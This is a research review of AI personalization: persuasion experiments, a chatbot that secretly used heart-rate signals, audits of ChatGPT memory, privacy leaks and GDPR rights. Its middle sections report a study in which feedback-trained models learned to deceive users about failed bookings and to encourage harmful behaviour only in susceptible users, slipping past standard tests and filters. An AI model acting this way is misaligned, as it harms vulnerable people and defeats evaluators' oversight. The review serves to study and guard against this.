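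In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored appeals raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored appeals received an average of 13.7% of the 10-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain from correct tailoring was statistically significant but only about a quarter of a cent. Because the six charities competed for the same bonus, the result mostly shows which appeals people favoured, not how much more they would give if every appeal were tailored.

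False tailoring did more damage to people's opinion of the appeals. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's generic and correctly tailored appeals 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, and its falsely tailored ones 4.55. A wrong profile made no significant difference to the ratings of appeals written by people, perhaps because people followed the profile less closely than GPT-4.5 did.

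The break-even rule from the start of the report gives very different answers depending on which of these numbers we use. For the donations in the second experiment, it is

(11.1 − 11.0) / (13.7 − 11.0) = 4%

so a fundraiser should tailor the appeal even if the profile is usually wrong. For the ratings of GPT-4.5's appeals, and for Hackenburg and Margetts's political messages, even a correct profile did no better than the generic version, so no level of accuracy would be enough. These are noisy averages, and a profile that is wrong in every respect is worse than most real mistakes. But they don't support the idea that a persuader who knows more about you can always move you further.

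### A chatbot that reads your pulse

Unlike age or politics, a person's reactions change from one sentence to the next in a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a chatbot can use those reactions. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the headset passed changes in their heart rate and pupil size to the model. Participants didn't know about this until halfway through the session.

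Before they knew, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's position 53% of the time with the signals and 26% of the time without them.

These are large differences for such a small study, but the signals may not have caused them. When Wei and colleagues withheld the signals, they also removed the prompt's instructions to work out the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the sensing. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. It may have argued more firmly, which could have worked just as well with a stranger's signals. Giving the model someone else's recordings, with the same instructions, would help settle this.

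The study fits the definition of manipulation better than the others because the adaptation was secret. After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot less persuasive, but there was no comparable change in how far their opinions moved. The conversations after disclosure always came last, so the lower ratings may have had another cause. Knowing about the sensing didn't make it easy to detect. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them.

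### Why knowing more may add so little

A user model helps a persuader only if different people respond best to different messages. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research suggesting that political messages tend to move different groups in similar ways. If so, tailoring would add little to a strong generic argument.

The experiments may also have used the wrong information. Knowing that someone is 52 and votes Conservative doesn't tell you why they oppose a policy. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had better results when ChatGPT matched messages to psychological traits such as personality and moral values. These messages influenced people's attitudes and stated intentions in consumer marketing, politics and health. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies released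 up to October 2025, describes a similar result for political ads matched to personality but calls the evidence on targeted political messages mixed.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own explanations of their opinions and still gained less than a point, so better information can't be the whole answer. The "generic" models may have learned much the same thing from the conversation, since people usually say what they think and why over seven turns. If so, some of the 2.94-point advantage of conversation over a fixed message comes from a kind of personalization, and a profile supplied in advance would add little that the model doesn't learn anyway.

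Every conversation in these experiments also lasted only minutes, whereas an assistant with long-term memory could notice that an appeal to thrift failed in March, try an appeal to family in April, and keep a record of what worked. It may also know about a user's fears and quarrels, and the user may have come to trust it. None of the experiments tested anything like that. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts themselves reject the conclusion that AI can't make personalized persuasion more effective, and they expect future experiments to find advantages.

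Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders. Pooling studies doesn't yet help estimate the effect of personalization, because only one of their 12 comparisons involved it, and that one came from Salvi and colleagues' debates. For now, the best estimate is Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points, which applies to a single political conversation with a stranger.

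### Learning to target the few who reward it

In all these experiments, someone asked the writer or the model to persuade. An assistant can also learn to manipulate people when its developer only wants them to be satisfied. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each model repeatedly talked to the users and learned from the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

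The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations at first. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also wrote the simulated users' replies and gave their ratings, except that GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings when users were deciding whether to try something harmful. In the first set of tests, every user would reward bad behaviour:

| Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
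|---|---|---|
| Talking through a problem, as in therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

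The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. But most real people would probably not approve of a chatbot encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. This could happen even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

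As in the antibiotics example, a model that can tell its users apart can please a few of them with bad advice without losing any ratings from the rest. Targeting susceptible users therefore improves its overall ratings however few of them there are, although the gain is smaller when the group is smaller.

This is a much stronger reason to personalize than any in the persuasion experiments, where the same message worked fairly well on everyone. Here one group rewards exactly what the other punishes, so a policy that treats them differently is rewarded far more than any compromise.

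Williams and colleagues also had some models write out their reasoning before replying. In it, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But if we judge manipulation by what training rewarded, as Jones and Bergen suggest, the lack of a stated motive matters little.

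### Why ordinary tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. Even the models trained entirely with susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, there was no difference from the original model.

This kind of harm is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a model gives terrible advice to every susceptible user and good advice to everyone else, for an overall failure rate of 2%. That could look like occasional carelessness, and an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no failures. A standard test is even less likely to find the problem, because its questions don't come from someone who sounds dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only when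 its input contains a particular trigger, which in this case is a kind of person.

An auditor could look for manipulation that targets particular users by asking the assistant the same question on behalf of two users who differ in one trait and comparing the answers. Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with such a pair. But the auditor has to guess which trait to vary, and some differences between the answers will be legitimate personalization.

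### Safeguards that failed or backfired

As a first safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the model scored better on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the safeguard had worked.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including a detailed set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got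 through.

In the booking conversations, filtering produced a different kind of manipulation. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would have discovered the lie at the airport, but those who decide to stay home may never find out that the booking tool was broken.

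Checking finished models in the same way has similar limits. GPT-4o-mini could recognize open encouragement of drug use, but it often missed subtler steering. The check also has to use conversations like those from training, because others may not contain the trigger. Usually only the developer has such conversations.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues decided what the susceptible ones would reward. The results show what a model can learn if some people give such ratings, but not how many people do or how badly advice from a real product would affect them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that collecting those ratings from vulnerable people would be hard to justify. They point to a separate experiment in which training on human ratings taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were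 right. That makes the general mechanism more believable, but the experiment involved no targeting. The models in the simulated experiments were also small by current standards, although the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The evidence for a small effect comes from short conversations in the persuasion experiments. Most of these experiments involved hundreds or thousands of real people, but the models had no opportunity to learn over months which users would give in to which tactics. The evidence for a dangerous effect comes from long training with simulated people.

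A generic assistant would avoid some of these dangers. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater it will face. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't give its worst advice only to the few who would reward it. The same is true of an assistant that can't tell its users apart. Removing an assistant's long-term memory may not be enough to prevent targeting, though, since people also reveal a lot about themselves within a single conversation.

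Making an assistant generic doesn't stop it from exploiting weaknesses that all users share. None of the simulated travellers could see that the booking tool had failed, so the model could earn a thumbs-up by lying without knowing anything about them. To prevent this, the developer has to change what earns the reward, for example by checking that the booking exists before counting the thumbs-up.

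## An audit of what ChatGPT remembers about its users

The contents of a user's profile limit how an assistant can use it to help or manipulate them. Outsiders normally can't check those contents because the profiles are in private accounts. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) got around this in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* by using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty ChatGPT users recruited through the site Prolific obtained their chat histories this way and donated them to the study.

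In the system studied, ChatGPT saved a note by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each call left a trace in the exported history. Dash and colleagues searched for these traces and matched each one to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 notes from 1,058 conversations with 65 of the 80 people. In those conversations, about one message in eleven led to a note.

### Who decided what to save

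The researchers searched the matching messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" to find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each note. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a word. ChatGPT had written the other 96% of the notes without being asked, which OpenAI's rules allowed if a detail seemed useful for later conversations.

A keyword search can miss requests. "From now on, use metric units" contains none of the listed words, all of them English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found nearly the same result in 7,051 notes about 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its search also included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, and it still classed 95% of the notes as automatic.

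### What the notes contained

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o classify every note using the GDPR's definitions. It classified 28% of the notes as containing personal data and 7% as containing "special category" data, the GDPR's term for information that needs extra protection, such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. About a third of the participants had a note about their health. OpenAI said on its help page at the time that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

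The 28% figure is rough because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 notes. It also probably understates how many notes are legally personal data, since the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Even "User is learning to bake" qualifies if it belongs to an account with a name and an email address. The figure is better read as the share of notes that GPT-4o classed as personal when it read each one on its own.

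GPT-4o found psychological information in 52% of the notes, meaning something about what the user felt, wanted, intended, believed or knew. Most of it was fairly ordinary. Nearly three-quarters of these notes recorded a desire, a category that included everyday preferences and goals. Others were much more personal, such as one that described the user as "feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family" and another that described a fear of failure in career decisions.

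### Accurate and therefore revealing

On average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included ChatGPT's own earlier notes. The overlap with the message that triggered the note was only 47%. The study's abstract misreports the 84% as the share of notes directly grounded in what users had said. A false note can have high word overlap because a long history contains most common words. If earlier notes included "User has two cats" and "User's sister is allergic to nuts", every word of "User is allergic to cats" would match.

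GPT-4o's ratings of the same notes are more informative. It rated 77% as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14% as following logically from what the user had said, and 9% as having little or no support. Some of that last group may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o had no access to. Others were guesses, such as a note that a user likes Nirvana, made after the user asked for "bands like Nirvana". With about 32 notes per person, 9% is roughly three doubtful notes each.

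This accuracy improves ChatGPT's advice but harms privacy, because it also makes the notes more useful to anyone else who can read them. If ChatGPT correctly notes that someone has rheumatoid arthritis, it can suggest exercises that are easy on the joints. An insurer that obtained the note could also rely on it, because such notes are usually right. Mistakes don't protect the user either, since a false note about drug use can do as much damage as a true one if somebody believes it.

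The 80 participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. Fifty-eight were men. They were all willing to show researchers their chats, so people with more sensitive histories may be missing.

OpenAI has since replaced these saved notes with its background process, so it no longer makes much sense to ask who started each note. We can't tell from the audit whether the new notes contain more or less sensitive information than the old ones.

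### Guesses that build up

A generic assistant would keep no such notes, which helps with some privacy problems more than others. One problem is that an assistant can work out things a user has chosen not to say. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had 30 sessions with a support agent and were told not to state any of eight facts about themselves. By the end, guesses about three to six of the eight facts were correct, mostly when the agent had access to memory.

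The agent's own remarks may be part of the reason. With memory, it mentioned the eight facts about four times as often, and people usually didn't correct it. Someone who ignores "since you have children" hasn't confirmed having any, but a memory system could easily record the silence as confirmation. A generic assistant can also make guesses about a user within a single conversation, but it can't build on them across thirty conversations.

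### The right fact in the wrong place

An assistant can also repeat something the user did tell it, but to the wrong person. Privacy researchers call the relevant standard *contextual integrity*, an idea that Hannoon and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Helen Nissenbaum. Under this standard, a flow of information should suit the people involved, its purpose and the norms of the setting, so sorting facts into private and public isn't enough. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not their landlord. The same chatbot may discuss the depression one day and write to the landlord another, so it has to work out for itself what belongs in the letter.

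*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented users, each described by more than 100 facts. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which uses the same test, lists applying for a bank loan and emailing a landlord as example tasks. Labels mark which facts are appropriate to share in each task. An applicant's medical history, for instance, doesn't belong in a loan application. In *CIMemories*, leading models shared facts inappropriately at rates of up to 69%.

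Small risks also add up. In *It Takes Two* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the facts at least once after 48 tasks. Suppose it had the same chance p of leaking a given fact in every task, independently of the others. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.26

which gives p = 0.6%. An assistant could therefore seem very discreet in any one letter and still leak a quarter of what it knows over a year of letters. After training to judge what each setting called for, the model stayed below 5%, so developers can reduce this problem a lot without removing memory.

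Commercial assistants can make the same mistake. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) told Gemini 83 details about invented users and later had it send emails. In 31.9% of the tests, the email included the remembered detail being tested, even though it hadn't come up in that conversation. Leaked details included treatment after a miscarriage and a user's immigration status. The researchers assumed that harmful or careless prompts would trigger the leaks, so the result shows that they are possible but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

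### One file with everything in it

Zaman and Hoque warn that saved health notes could reach others through a data leak, a compromised account or a shared family device. They found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations. About 2% of the saved notes concerned stigmatized topics such as mental illness, HIV or drug use.

A note can be more revealing than the chats behind it because it brings scattered facts together. One example from the audit, with the details changed to protect the user, combines a family farm, an age of 52 and treatment for severe depression. A neighbour might recognize the person from those facts without a name. Notes can also outlast the problem they describe, as when a question about a cough is saved as a "persistent dry cough".

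Still, an account without memory usually contains the old chats, and a thief could have another chatbot summarize them. A generic assistant protects users from this kind of theft only if they also delete their chats.

### Choosing advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system can use memories and past chats to choose an ad if the user has both memory and personalized ads switched on. Users can stop ChatGPT from using memories and past chats for ads without turning off memory, but they will still see ads, based more on the current conversation. Personalized ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

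OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats or memories, that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that no ads appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. If so, advertisers learn very little about the user, but the profile still helps decide which ads each user sees. An assistant without memory could also show relevant ads, because a question about running shoes is enough to choose one.

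### What the controls do

ChatGPT's users can limit all this, but each control covers only part of what OpenAI stores. The table draws on OpenAI's memory page, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

| Control | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off Memory | Stops personalization from memory | Past chats, which ChatGPT can learn from again if the user turns Memory back on |
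| "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT using that note | The original chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Delete a chat | Hides it at once and schedules its erasure within 30 days | Any separate memory ChatGPT saved from it |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
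| Use a temporary chat | Keeps the conversation out of memory, model training and the chat history | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days |

OpenAI may keep deleted chats longer if security or the law requires it, or if the company has already separated them from the user's account.

Someone who regrets telling ChatGPT about their depression therefore has to delete the saved memory and the chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other mentions. The summary may not list everything, so they can't use it to confirm that nothing is left.

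Jarin and colleagues tested how well such controls work in five assistants. They mentioned the 83 details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but kept the memories, asked each assistant directly about the details, and compared those it revealed at least once with those on its memory page. Finally, they deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows four of the assistants. The last two columns give the share of individual answers that revealed the right detail.

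| Assistant | Details on the memory page | Details revealed when asked | Revealing answers, memories kept | Revealing answers, memories deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT's answers revealed far more than its memory page showed, while Claude's page listed as many items as its answers revealed. Copilot revealed about as much after the memories were deleted as before. ChatGPT still revealed information 48 hours after deletion, but that is well within OpenAI's 30-day limit, so the result shows that deletion isn't immediate but can't show whether anything remains after the deadline. Claude and Gemini revealed almost nothing after the same wait, so a long delay seems avoidable.

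The researchers used free accounts in June and July 2026, while OpenAI was still bringing its new memory system to free users, so the ChatGPT figures may describe the old system, the new one or both.

Another option, which Jarin and colleagues suggest but don't test, is to store the most sensitive notes on the user's own device, where a thief who broke into the company's servers wouldn't find them. But if the language model runs on those servers, the device still has to send it any note needed for an answer. Only notes never needed for an answer would stay completely private, unless the model runs on the device as well.

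### Rewriting the question

Dash and colleagues' tool, Attribution Shield, checks a message before the user sends it. It predicts what ChatGPT would save, warns the user if that information would be sensitive, and suggests less personal wording. For example, it suggests changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In effect, the user can ask for a generic answer to one question and leave memory on for the rest.

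The tool uses open language models, which the researchers either trained on data from five users or showed ten examples. When two of the researchers compared its predictions with ChatGPT's real notes, they rated 78% to 84% as very similar. They then tested the rewriting on about 36 messages that had led to notes:

| How the tool learned | Rewrite more private, according to GPT-4o | Rewrite more private, according to the researchers | Answer still useful, according to the researchers |
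|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 94.4% | 100% | 87% |
| Examples in the prompt | 100% | 95.8% | 91% |

Most answers remained useful, but the privacy test was easy to pass. The judges only had to say which of two messages revealed less about the user, and the researchers didn't check whether ChatGPT would still save a note from the reworded message. A system that infers from a request for similar bands that someone likes Nirvana might also infer that someone asking how to quit cannabis uses it.

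The researchers also chose messages that had produced a note when the subject first came up, so earlier conversation mattered less than it often does. Rewriting a message is harder when the personal details are the point of the question. Someone with a high potassium reading can ask about "a patient" instead of "me", but they can't leave out their other symptoms and expect the same advice. They also have to trust whoever runs the rewriting tool, since it receives the original message.

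### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR's definition of personal data covers both what a user states about themselves and what ChatGPT infers about them, even if the inference is wrong. Under Article 9, a company may process special category data only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to facts someone could deduce from other data. The case was about publishing a partner's name, which could reveal a person's sexual orientation. A note that a man is planning a holiday with his husband would presumably be protected too.

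Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their personal data and to know why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company expects to keep it. The company normally has a month to respond. A memory summary that leaves things out isn't a full answer to such a request, though it may be handy for everyday use. Article 16 also lets people have inaccurate data corrected. Article 20 gives them a separate right to move data to another company, but this covers only data they "provided", and guidance from European regulators excludes inferences. Someone switching to another chatbot could therefore insist on taking their chats in a reusable format, but not the profile ChatGPT had inferred from them.

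Article 17 gives users the right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when the user withdraws the consent the company relied on. The company must then erase the data "without undue delay". It can refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data.

Data is much harder to erase once a company has trained a model on it. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts for training unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone", and deleting a note afterwards doesn't undo that training. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which says that correcting or erasing data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.
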